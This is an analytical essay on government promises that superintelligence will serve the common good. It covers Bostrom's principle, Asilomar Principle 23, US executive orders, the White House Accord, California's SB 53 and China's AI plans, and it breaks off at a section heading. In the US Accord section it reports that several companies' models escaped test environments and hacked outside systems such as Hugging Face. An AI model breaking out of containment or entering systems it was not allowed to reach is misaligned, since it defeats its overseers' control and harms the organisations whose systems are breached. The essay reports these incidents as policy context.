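# How governments promise that superintelligence will serve the common good

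## What the promise means and how to test it

Governments that publish plans for artificial intelligence (AI) nearly always say that it will benefit the public. Some mean their own citizens, others mean all of humanity, and some make the promise about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Any such statement is a public-benefit commitment, whether it is a sentence in a speech or a duty that a court can enforce. The two are often worded in much the same way. To judge such a promise, a reader has to know what its terms mean and what kind of document it appears in.

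### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field of interest. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, later described the economic side as cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Developers treat superintelligence as the stage after artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* defines AGI as the point at which an AI matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond that. The US government has used "Super Intelligence", capitalised and in two words, as its official name for all AI, whatever its abilities, since 29 September 2026, the date of the White House's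 *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that developers still use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system, but AI has begun to do things that no human had managed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. According to Liu (2026), in *黎曼猜想证明获认证*, the community around the proof-checking program Lean confirmed the proof, some 17 million lines of code, a day after Alpöge announced it.

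Governments have reasons to plan ahead. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn point out that machines that replace labour would shift income from wages to capital, which is already less evenly distributed than wages. They also think that whoever builds the first superintelligence might gain an advantage large enough to determine everyone else's future.

### Four expressions that sound alike

AI strategies use "the common good", "AI as a public good", "the public interest" and "benefit to all humanity" interchangeably, but these terms mean different things. A reader who confuses them will misjudge who is supposed to benefit and what evidence would show that they had.

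The common good is a concept from political philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* describes it as the facilities, "whether material, cultural or institutional", that members of a community provide to all members because they owe it to one another to care for certain shared interests. Courts, public parks, clean air and freedom of speech are typical examples. The obligation comes from the members' relationship to one another. For example, a family home is part of the family's common good because being a family requires its members to look after one another's shelter and safety.

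This separates the common good from any total of individual welfare. A classical utilitarian seeks the best sum of pleasure and pain across all sentient creatures, regardless of how those creatures relate to one another. A country could therefore grow much richer through AI without adding anything to its common good. The encyclopedia gives the example of a "private society", whose members fill every public post because the pay is good and care only about their own lives and circles. Its courts and schools may run perfectly well, but philosophers in the common good tradition still think it defective because nobody cares about the shared institutions themselves.

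The same philosophers disagree about other questions, and Berendt (2018), in *AI for the Common Good?!*, a critique of how AI researchers use the phrase, describes two of their disputes. The first is between a communal view, on which the interests that matter are those people have simply as citizens, and a distributive view, which starts from groups with competing interests who need a rule for dividing what there is. The second is over whether anyone can list in advance what is good for all, or can only set a fair procedure for deciding it. Berendt distrusts ready-made lists, partly because the authoritarian regimes of the twentieth century all claimed to serve some common good. She also thinks a procedure is not enough on its own, because if a society tolerates everything, intolerant people may destroy its tolerance.

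Economists use "public good" in a much narrower sense. Such a good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can shut others out. National defence is the standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. The concept supports an argument for public funding. Suppose Bob and Sally would each gain 100 from a radio station that costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But Bob does better by keeping his money whether or not Sally pays. If she pays for the station alone, he gains 100 for nothing, and if she pays nothing, he would lose 50 by paying alone. Sally reasons the same way, so the station never opens, although both wanted it. Many economists conclude that the state should step in.

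Whether AI is a public good in this sense depends on which part of AI is meant. According to the encyclopedia, the idea of a steam engine is a public good, but a particular engine is not. Similarly, anyone can use a published AI method without taking it from anyone else, but compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, is rival and easy to restrict. Subscription services admit only those who pay. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) points out that even a model everyone may download can be out of reach for people who lack the data, computing resources and expertise to use it. So when a government calls AI a public good, that is untrue of most current AI services. The government may mean that it intends to make them more like public goods, since law and public spending partly determine who can exclude whom, in which case it is promising to spend public money.

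The public interest is the closest of the four to the common good. Some theorists treat the two as synonyms, but the theorist Douglass, cited in *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026), says that a higher political authority determines what the common good includes, whereas in a democracy the people themselves interpret the public interest. Züger and colleagues adopt an account in which the public interest has no fixed content. People have to work it out issue by issue, through fair procedure, and the public may be a region, a country or something larger.

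An auditor therefore can't certify that an AI system is "in the public interest", but can check how a project pursued that goal. The audit method developed by Züger and colleagues uses five criteria: whether the system's owners justified it publicly, whether it serves equity, whether the people it affects had a say in the design, whether the technical safeguards are sound, and whether outsiders can validate the results.

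A promise to benefit all humanity covers more people than the citizens of one country. The best-known argument for it is based on risk. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If superintelligence could end in catastrophe, she shares that risk without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefit if things go well. It is less clear that humanity is the kind of community the common good presupposes. Political philosophers usually have the citizens of one political community in mind, though Catholic teaching extends the term to the whole human family. Someone who doubts that any worldwide civic bond exists can still accept the argument about the girl, because it depends only on her exposure to the risk.

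### Bostrom's principle and Principle 23

Two short statements linked superintelligence to the common good, and much of the later language echoes them. The first is the "common good principle" in Bostrom's 2014 book, which allows people to develop superintelligence only if all of humanity benefits and only if it serves "widely shared ethical ideals". In a note, Bostrom also calls for due consideration of animals and digital minds.

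Bostrom had prudential reasons as well as the moral one. If everybody stands to gain from any project's success, rivals have less cause to race and to cut corners on safety. He also thought most people should want a guaranteed share for selfish reasons. Nearly everyone would choose one galaxy's worth of resources for certain over a one-in-a-billion chance of owning a billion galaxies, although the expected number of galaxies is the same. This argument works only for people for whom each additional galaxy matters less. A utilitarian who values each additional happy life as much as the last has no reason to prefer the guaranteed share, and Bostrom concedes that a person who cares mainly about being richer than everyone else doesn't either. Each party can see the sense in a promise to share while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first, but the case gets harder to make as a front-runner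 emerges.

The second statement came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, held in early January 2017 according to CSER (2017), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Under the last of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), headed "Common Good", superintelligence should "only be developed" to serve such widely shared ideals, and the benefit must go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

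Only the order of the two conditions and the last six words are new, and those six words concern governments directly. On a weak reading, they forbid a single state from keeping everything, so a country may put its own citizens first as long as others gain something. On a stronger reading, no state may develop superintelligence mainly for itself, and most national strategies would fall short. The wording does not make clear which reading is intended.

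### From a speech to a treaty

Bostrom expected individuals and organisations to adopt the principle first as a moral commitment, and thought states might later write it "into law and treaty". He thought a vague formulation was good enough to start with, but that it would eventually have to become a set of "specific verifiable requirements". Governments have several kinds of instrument for this, listed here from the weakest legal force to the strongest.

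| Instrument | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Nobody | The speaker changes course |
| National AI strategy | Nobody outside government, and ministries only as far as their own leaders insist | A new government or a new strategy replaces it |
| Voluntary accord | Those who sign, by their word alone | A signatory walks away |
| Budget line | The department that holds the money and, through the terms of a grant, those who take it | The money runs out or the legislature does not renew it |
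| Executive order | Agencies under the president or government that issues it | A successor revokes it, or a court strikes it down |
| Statute | Everyone whom the text covers, companies included | The legislature repeals it, or a court strikes it down |
| Treaty | States that ratify it | A state withdraws |

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no penalty of its own if broken. A binding obligation is a legal duty that a court or regulator can enforce, and for a private company it normally comes from a statute. An executive order binds officials, not private companies. For example, Giella reports that when the US president told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", California's governor ordered state agencies to keep it.

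Treaties rank highest because a state that has ratified one has a duty to other states and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. But their reach is limited. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn mention the two United Nations human rights covenants of 1966, which nearly every state has ratified, and note that China has not ratified the one on civil and political rights, nor the United States the one on economic, social and cultural rights. Treaties usually affect companies only once national law implements them.

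Legal force is also a poor guide to practical effect. A budget line that pays for computers in rural clinics may do more for the people there than a treaty full of principles. And a legislature can adopt a text that isn't legally binding. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) repeats Principle 23 word for word, but only in the preamble of a concurrent resolution, which expresses the legislators' view and imposes no duty on anyone who builds AI.

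### Five questions, put to Principle 23

Whatever the instrument, a reader can test a public-benefit commitment by asking five things:

1. Who is to benefit?
2. What are they to receive?
3. Who must act?
4. What must they do, and by when?
5. What follows if they do not?

Principle 23 is clear that the beneficiary should be all humanity, not one state or organisation. But the document is inconsistent about who should benefit. Under Principle 14, AI should benefit "as many people as possible", while under Principle 15, prosperity should reach "all of humanity". Berendt noticed this inconsistency and added that "as many people as possible" means little unless someone specifies what is possible.

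The principle is much vaguer about what people should receive. It doesn't specify whether "benefit" means money, medicine, a vote on how the systems work or merely the absence of catastrophe, and it doesn't say how to divide it. Its wording might allow one company to keep nearly everything as long as each person on Earth got a free chatbot. Berendt similarly complains that nobody has said what the "widely shared ethical ideals" are, or what to do when they conflict.

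A promise that superintelligence will serve the common good can be specific enough to check. For example, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn calculate what it would take to give every person 40,000 dollars a year from 5 percent of world output. Payments to 7.6 billion people would total about 300 trillion dollars a year, so annual world output would have to reach roughly 6,000 trillion dollars, or 50 to 75 times its 2017 level. They do not predict that this will happen.

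The third question has no answer. Nobody is named as responsible for developing superintelligence in the promised way, and the passive "be developed" makes that omission easy to miss. The Future of Life Institute's page records 5,720 signatures, but the invitation above the form asks people only to demonstrate their support, which is much less than accepting a duty. Signatures from researchers also did not make any state answerable for anything.

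Principle 23 also sets no deadline, though the word "only" could serve as one, because it makes the benefit of all a condition of building superintelligence in the first place. Read this way, the principle is closer to a conditional ban than to a promise. But someone would have to judge whether the condition holds before building starts, and the principle specifies neither a judge nor a test. In 2025 the same institute went further in a statement that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". One could at least try to measure these conditions, though the statement does not specify who would do so.

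The principle sets no penalty for ignoring it. A government or company that built superintelligence for itself alone would break no law by doing so and would face only public criticism. Better drafting can fix part of this. Bostrom's book suggested that firms pledge to share all profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) developed the idea, proposing that AI firms commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. This proposal specifies who must act, what they must give and what event triggers the obligation. It still depends on firms agreeing to sign before any of them has a serious prospect of earning the money.

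## The United States: a race for "Super Intelligence" on behalf of Americans

Most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are American, so the US government's promises about AI matter well beyond its borders. Since January 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has described its aim as winning a global race and has promised the benefits to Americans. It works mainly through executive orders and a voluntary accord with six companies. Congress has not agreed on a law for frontier AI, so the enforceable duties written specifically for frontier developers come from the states, above all California. The administration wants to override such laws.

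### From "global AI dominance" to a "Golden Age"

Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed in January 2025, made it US policy to sustain and enhance "global AI dominance" in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order imposed requirements only on the government. Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan, and agencies had to find and undo Biden-era measures that stood in the way. Later documents kept dominance as the aim but varied somewhat on who was supposed to benefit.

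| Document | Aim | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14179 (January 2025) | Dominance, as a means to flourishing, competitiveness and security | "All Americans", in the opening section |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Victory in a race for dominance | The American people, with allies on the winning side |
| Order 14365 (December 2025) | Dominance through a single, light national framework | The nation, and AI companies freed from differing state laws |
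| ai.gov (autumn 2026) | Dominance in "super intelligence" | The American people |

The policy clause of the January order referred to "human flourishing" without specifying whose. By July this had become flourishing "for the American people", and the phrase remains on the government's AI website, under the title *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*. According to the site, the country with the biggest "SI ecosystem" sets the world's standards and becomes richer and safer as a result. Other countries appear only as competitors or as places where American standards will apply.

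Order 14409 of June 2026 belongs to a different line of policy. It concerns early government access to new AI models, so it offers the public protection more than a share of the gains.

The promise of a Golden Age is too vague to audit, but the administration has also announced smaller measures and promises that are easier to check. The Action Plan promised that workers and their families would gain from AI, and proposed a research hub in the Labor Department to study AI's effect on jobs. In September 2026 Trump unveiled America.gov, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes as an AI-powered front door to federal services. There is also an education programme and a competition for schoolchildren, and Giella reports that the Department of Energy has made a round of awards for scientific research with AI. Trump told reporters that technology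 companies would make "massive contributions to communities" near their data centres, but gave no figure, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Some of these measures may prove useful, but none gives Americans a claim on the money that AI makes, as the Windfall Clause would by specifying who must pay and what triggers payment.

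### The renaming of AI

Trump tried out the name "super intelligence" at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between that and "superior intelligence". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence", and the order cites no other consultation. Trump signed it on 29 September. It works as follows:

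1. Federal departments and agencies must write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes.
2. Old rules, contracts and grants are exempt.
3. SI means whatever federal law already defines as AI.
4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute.

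The definition stayed the same because it is in a statute, which a president cannot amend by order. It covers any "machine-based system" that, given objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". A film recommendation service and a bank's credit-scoring program both meet this definition, so both are now officially Super Intelligence.

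Federal promises are easy to misread because the government now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean ordinary AI. A promise that Super Intelligence will serve the American people therefore commits nobody to anything about machines that far exceed human ability. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) warn of this ambiguity in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. The government gave a promotional reason for the new term, saying it was meant to reflect the "limitless opportunities" that the technology creates for the American people.

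Kratsios's 60 days ended on 28 November, but Giella was still giving the borrowed definition on 6 December. A new definition would need a vote in Congress, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, has guaranteed that from 2027 Congress will use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or near real superintelligence. The change is incomplete even within the executive branch. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the global AI supply chain, describes it as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence but later uses "AI" four times.

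### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also signed an accord with executives from six technology companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). Leading AI companies had made similar promises to the Biden White House three years earlier, in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). A series of incidents prompted the new promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments, some of them into other organisations' systems.

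Trump posted the original on Truth Social. It has one page of text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and a page of signatures. The text says that companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits, much like those banks use to control risk. In the first layer, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly with regard to cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems. In the second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things. In the fourth, a committee of independent directors receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

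The Accord answers the third of the five questions best. Principle 23 left open who had to act, whereas the Accord makes each company responsible for its own technology and assigns work to particular people inside it. According to the longest press quotation, in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the signers want "a positive future for the American people and the world", which includes more beneficiaries than the executive orders do. But the Accord offers the world only safety. Its four layers contain no share of profits, no access for people who cannot pay and no say in what the companies build.

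An outsider could check parts of the fourth answer (what must be done and by when), such as whether a company has an independent board committee for this purpose. However, the layers have no dates. The company also chooses its own auditor, who reports to the directors and has no duty to publish the findings, so outsiders may learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The comparison is poor, because courts enforce a constitution against people who would rather ignore it. If a signer broke the Accord, the most likely consequence would be a rebuke from Trump, who is not independent of the signers.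 The Straits Times notes that Brockman and his wife gave a combined 25 million dollars in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with Trump.

The text leaves open whether the measures should eventually become "laws or regulations", and participants interpreted this differently. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as complete and said the companies were "accepting responsibility". So far, events have matched Sacks's interpretation. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier congressional report.

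Some of the defences of this arrangement are reasonable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, while noting that other questions remain open. Scott Kupor, a federal official who helps run the follow-up work, argues in Curi (2026), *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that a fixed set of rules could be out of date immediately and do unintended harm. He and other officials also think the Accord has more force than it seems, because audits and direct reports to the board have serious consequences under securities law. Once an auditor has told the directors about a fault, telling investors that all is well becomes legally risky for the company.

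Securities law puts real pressure on companies, but it protects investors. It punishes a company for misleading the people who buy its shares, and a company can be frank with them about a danger to everybody else. In Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, which Basu describes, the company warns prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A lawyer would call that good disclosure, but it does not protect people who own no shares.

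The fourth layer could matter more than its place at the end suggests. While the executives were at the White House, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In that account, OpenAI had people who saw the problem, but those above them would not act. A committee of independent directors with its own channel to the safety staff is meant to fill that gap, though whether it does depends on the directors. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks that only strong legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in how developers race one another would reduce the risks. Pascal also thinks the current race leads to unsafe decisions and that the American people bear the consequences.

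### Early access to models

Trump defended self-policing partly by saying that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models, but his own government already tries. Order 14409 concerns early access to new models, and the Commerce Department runs a voluntary review process that has covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi's sources.

Early access looks rather different from the Accord when judged by the five questions. Government officials gain first, because they learn what a model can do before everyone else. The public gains indirectly, if officials spot a danger and the developer fixes it, or if officials use the time to prepare defences. Agencies may also be interested mostly in using the model themselves. The developer has to hand over the model, and the department needs staff who can test it. As long as the reviews remain voluntary, a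 developer can decline one without breaking any rule, and an official who finds something alarming has to persuade the company to hold the model back.

Still, this is the one federal arrangement in which outsiders not hired by the developer examine a model on the public's behalf. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, have encouraged it behind the scenes. Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon worry that reviews and rules could slow development or reduce competition.

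### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump gave the job of reconciling these camps to a new body. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that he announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Kupor, who directs the federal government's personnel office, is also a co-chair. The choice of the Trade Commission's chairman is a little surprising, because the commission handles consumer protection and Trump had left it out five days earlier when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Before announcing the force, Trump had talked of a ten-person board to police AI safety.

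The Force has 120 days, ending in February 2027, and will mainly produce recommendations for the president. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups the Force is to consult: consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. This is the closest that federal policy comes to asking the public what it wants from AI. Kupor has said that he will begin his own consultations with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. He thinks one outcome may be to divide AI regulation among existing agencies. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the Force has also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it will not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

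Under the plan, Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Finance, which Clayton used to oversee as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, already has such a body. FINRA, a private organisation, writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI could supply the penalty that the Accord lacks.

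But FINRA works because a statute backs it. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong, so expulsion puts a firm out of that business, and the Commission has to approve the rules. An AI body without such a law could expel a member, but that company would be free to keep building models. The body could also write standards that suit the companies paying for it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety, security and public trust require the government and others to take part. The decision to watch for in February is therefore whether the Force asks Congress for a statute. A voluntary self-regulatory organisation would add meetings and standards to the Accord but would not change the consequences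 of a breach.

### California's statute and the federal attempt to override it

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day before the Accord. The two deal with many of the same dangers. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenues above 500 million dollars. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to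 a million dollars per violation.

The act answers the last three questions in full, with a named actor, a deadline and a penalty. But a million-dollar penalty is small for OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking at least 30 billion dollars in September 2026 at a valuation of roughly 1.4 trillion. SB 53 is also weaker than the Accord in one respect, because it requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require an outside audit.

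The Accord and SB 53 could reinforce each other. Under SB 53, a large developer is liable if it fails to follow its own published framework. If a signer of the Accord wrote the four layers into that framework, California's attorney general could take it to court for breaking them, whereas nobody can sue over the promise to Trump alone. Nothing obliges a company to do this, and its lawyers might well advise against it. But a company that means to keep its word loses little by making it enforceable, so a refusal would be evidence about its intentions.

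Duball reports that plaintiffs in a San Francisco class action have already cited SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that the AI acted autonomously. The suit concerns the breach by OpenAI's systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The act also makes a second, quite different commitment to public benefit by providing for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would give researchers and smaller innovators access to compute. Compute is the part of AI that people without money are least likely to get unless someone provides it. The consortium is due to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but this part of the act takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The federal government has a comparable project, the National AI Research Resource, which connects researchers with computing power and data, and which the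 2025 Action Plan supported.

Order 14365 is the administration's response to state laws like SB 53. Only Congress or a court can override a state statute, so Trump acted indirectly. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers onerous. States on that list risk losing some federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state ones, a measure aimed at duties like those in SB 53. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law overriding state rules, and the White House (2026) has since proposed a National Policy Framework for AI, which Congress has not enacted.

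The order treats the two halves of SB 53 differently. It told the drafters to leave alone state laws on child safety, computing infrastructure and a state's own use of AI. That exemption would probably cover CalCompute, but not the reporting duties. The administration thus accepts California spending its own money on public access to AI, but objects to the state telling developers what to disclose. The objection has some merit, because fifty different reporting regimes would be a burden, especially on small companies, though SB 53's revenue threshold spares small companies the heaviest duties. A federal standard could replace the state laws without loss to the public only if it were at least as demanding, and the Accord would fall short because it requires no public disclosure.

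### Can a race for dominance benefit everyone?

The United States can be dominant only if other countries are not, whereas everyone can share in a benefit to all humanity. This difference can make it seem that a government cannot pursue both goals, and that the talk of flourishing is only rhetoric added to a plan to win.

The administration argues that the benefits would spread through American leadership. The Action Plan called for exporting the whole American "stack", from chips to applications, to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. Because the leader also sets the standards, other countries would get technology built to American rules.

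The objection is too hasty, because one country can dominate a technology that benefits everyone. The US military built GPS and still controls it, and for years no other system came close, yet anyone on Earth with a receiver can use the signal for free.

Unlike American AI, however, GPS ran on satellites owned by the government, which decided to give the civilian signal away. Private companies own the leading AI models and charge for the best of them, and no federal document obliges them to do otherwise. An extra GPS user also costs nothing, whereas each chip sent abroad leaves one fewer at home. The export policy is to sell to friendly countries. Buyers do benefit from trade, often a great deal, but selling is not the same as sharing, because people in countries that cannot pay or that stay outside the alliance have no claim to anything.

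The claim about standards has a similar weakness. American standards would benefit other countries if the standards were good and those countries had some influence over them. The main federal standard for frontier safety is currently the Accord, which six executives and one president signed. Common Dreams reported that Kratsios told an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI". That position leaves foreign governments as customers, without influence over the standards. American policy may satisfy the weak reading of Principle 23, which requires only that others gain something, but it fails the strong reading, under which no state may develop superintelligence mainly for itself.

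Racing also adds risk that exports cannot offset. Bostrom argued that sharing is prudent because rivals who are guaranteed a share have less reason to cut corners. The United States offers no such guarantee, so people abroad, like the girl in Azerbaijan, bear more risk. Kupor summarized the administration's position as "we need to win", but many of the Americans who are meant to benefit have doubts. In a mid-September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development.

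The administration's best argument is probably that if somebody is going to dominate AI, people in other countries have to ask who would do it in America's place and on what terms. The obvious candidate is China, whose government says that AI should benefit all of humanity.

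## China: AI as a good for all humanity

Since 2023, China's government has said in its main statements on AI to other countries that AI should benefit all of humanity. Its plans for AI at home are mostly about the Chinese economy. The enforceable duties apply to services offered inside China. They protect both the public and the state, and sometimes they protect the state against the public. People in other countries have no enforceable claims under these documents, but Chinese companies have released some of the most capable AI models that anyone can download.

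### Humanity abroad, productivity at home

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative makes the wellbeing of humanity the goal of AI development and declares that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, sets out similar aims in 13 sections and adds that AI can be an international public good.

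The State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy a month later. It covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's wellbeing, the state's capacity to govern, and global cooperation. It mentions humanity under global cooperation. AI Plus also has targets, which the Initiative and the Action Plan lack. Adoption of the newest smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

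The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, is even more inward-looking. In a passage quoted in *The Stronger AI Gets, the More We Need What?* (Yang Jianlei, 2026), the plan calls for deepening AI Plus to serve economic and social development, improve governance and bring about a revolutionary leap in productive forces. Ordinary people may gain a lot from that. According to Yicai's report on the "AI Plus" policy system (2026), the planning agency wants to start with dangerous, dirty, tiring, tedious or difficult work, such as mining, working at height and disaster relief. Miners who no longer have to go underground are better off, provided they find other work.

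The difference between the two sets of documents matters to anyone who wants to check the promise, because the targets are in the domestic documents. The difference is not scandalous, since most governments put their own citizens first when they spend money.

### What the recurring phrases mean

"People-centred" translates 以人为本 (*yi ren wei ben*), literally "taking people as the root". Chinese leaders applied the phrase to social policy long before they applied it to AI. It does not generally mean that the individual's rights come first, though a Western reader may take it that way. Qing Yuan (2026), in *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, argues that Europe and the United States start from the separate individual, whereas developing countries see individual and public interests as a unity and care more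 about a fair chance to develop. The view attributed to developing countries is close to the communal view of the common good. It requires somebody to decide what the public interest is, and in China the Party does, so Berendt's warning about authoritarian regimes applies.

The Chinese phrase for "AI for good" is 智能向善 (*zhineng xiang shan*), meaning intelligence directed towards the good. Few governments would object to it. Qing Yuan concedes that countries agree on such phrases and then disagree about how to rank fairness, safety and development, so negotiations drag on without a decision.

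The third phrase, 国际公共产品 (*guoji gonggong chanpin*), means "international public good", but Chinese officials use the term more loosely than economists do. They have also applied it to the Belt and Road, although a railway is not free to all if the host country must repay the loan that built it. They seem to mean something that China helps to supply and that other countries may use. A downloadable model comes close to the economists' sense, but rented time on a Chinese company's servers does not.

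### The five questions, put to the Action Plan

The Action Plan says that all of humanity should benefit, with particular attention to the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. It is also more concrete than Principle 23 about what people should receive, including electricity and networks, data centres, computing power, shared data, open-source software and training, all of which one could count.

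However, the plan does not specify how much of these things must be supplied, or by whom. China calls on governments, international organisations, companies, research institutes, civil society and individuals to work together, so no one in particular is at fault if a country gets nothing. China itself does not commit to a fixed share of the work. The plan sets no deadlines for its measures and no consequences if nobody carries them out. It is a national strategy written for an international audience, and it is not legally binding.

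China's later actions are a fair test of such a document. China has since created an international organisation and offered training, while its companies have kept releasing models.

### Open models and 5,000 training places

The largest transfer so far has come from companies. Three Chinese developers have released frontier-class systems as open-weight models, so anyone may download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it on their own machines. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with about 1.6 trillion, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, with 743 billion. The weights are free to users who follow the licence. For those who would rather rent a model, comparable closed American models cost from a few times to more than ten times as much.

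Running a large model is expensive even when its weights are free. If each of Kimi K3's parameters took up four bits, storing the weights alone would take about 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 18 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A university in Lesotho is unlikely to have those chips. It could use a smaller model or rent a large one, and in either case it would benefit because open models push down other providers' prices. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that put 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital in a few developed countries, and adds that many developing countries also lack computing power and data in their own languages. Open weights help much more with the shortage of models than with the shortages of capital, computing power and data.

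China also announced 5,000 specialised AI training places for developing countries at the 2026 World AI Conference, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), published by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. Divided evenly among some 130 developing countries, that is fewer than 40 places each. This could help a small ministry with no AI staff, but it would do little for a country the size of Indonesia.

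### The World AI Cooperation Organization

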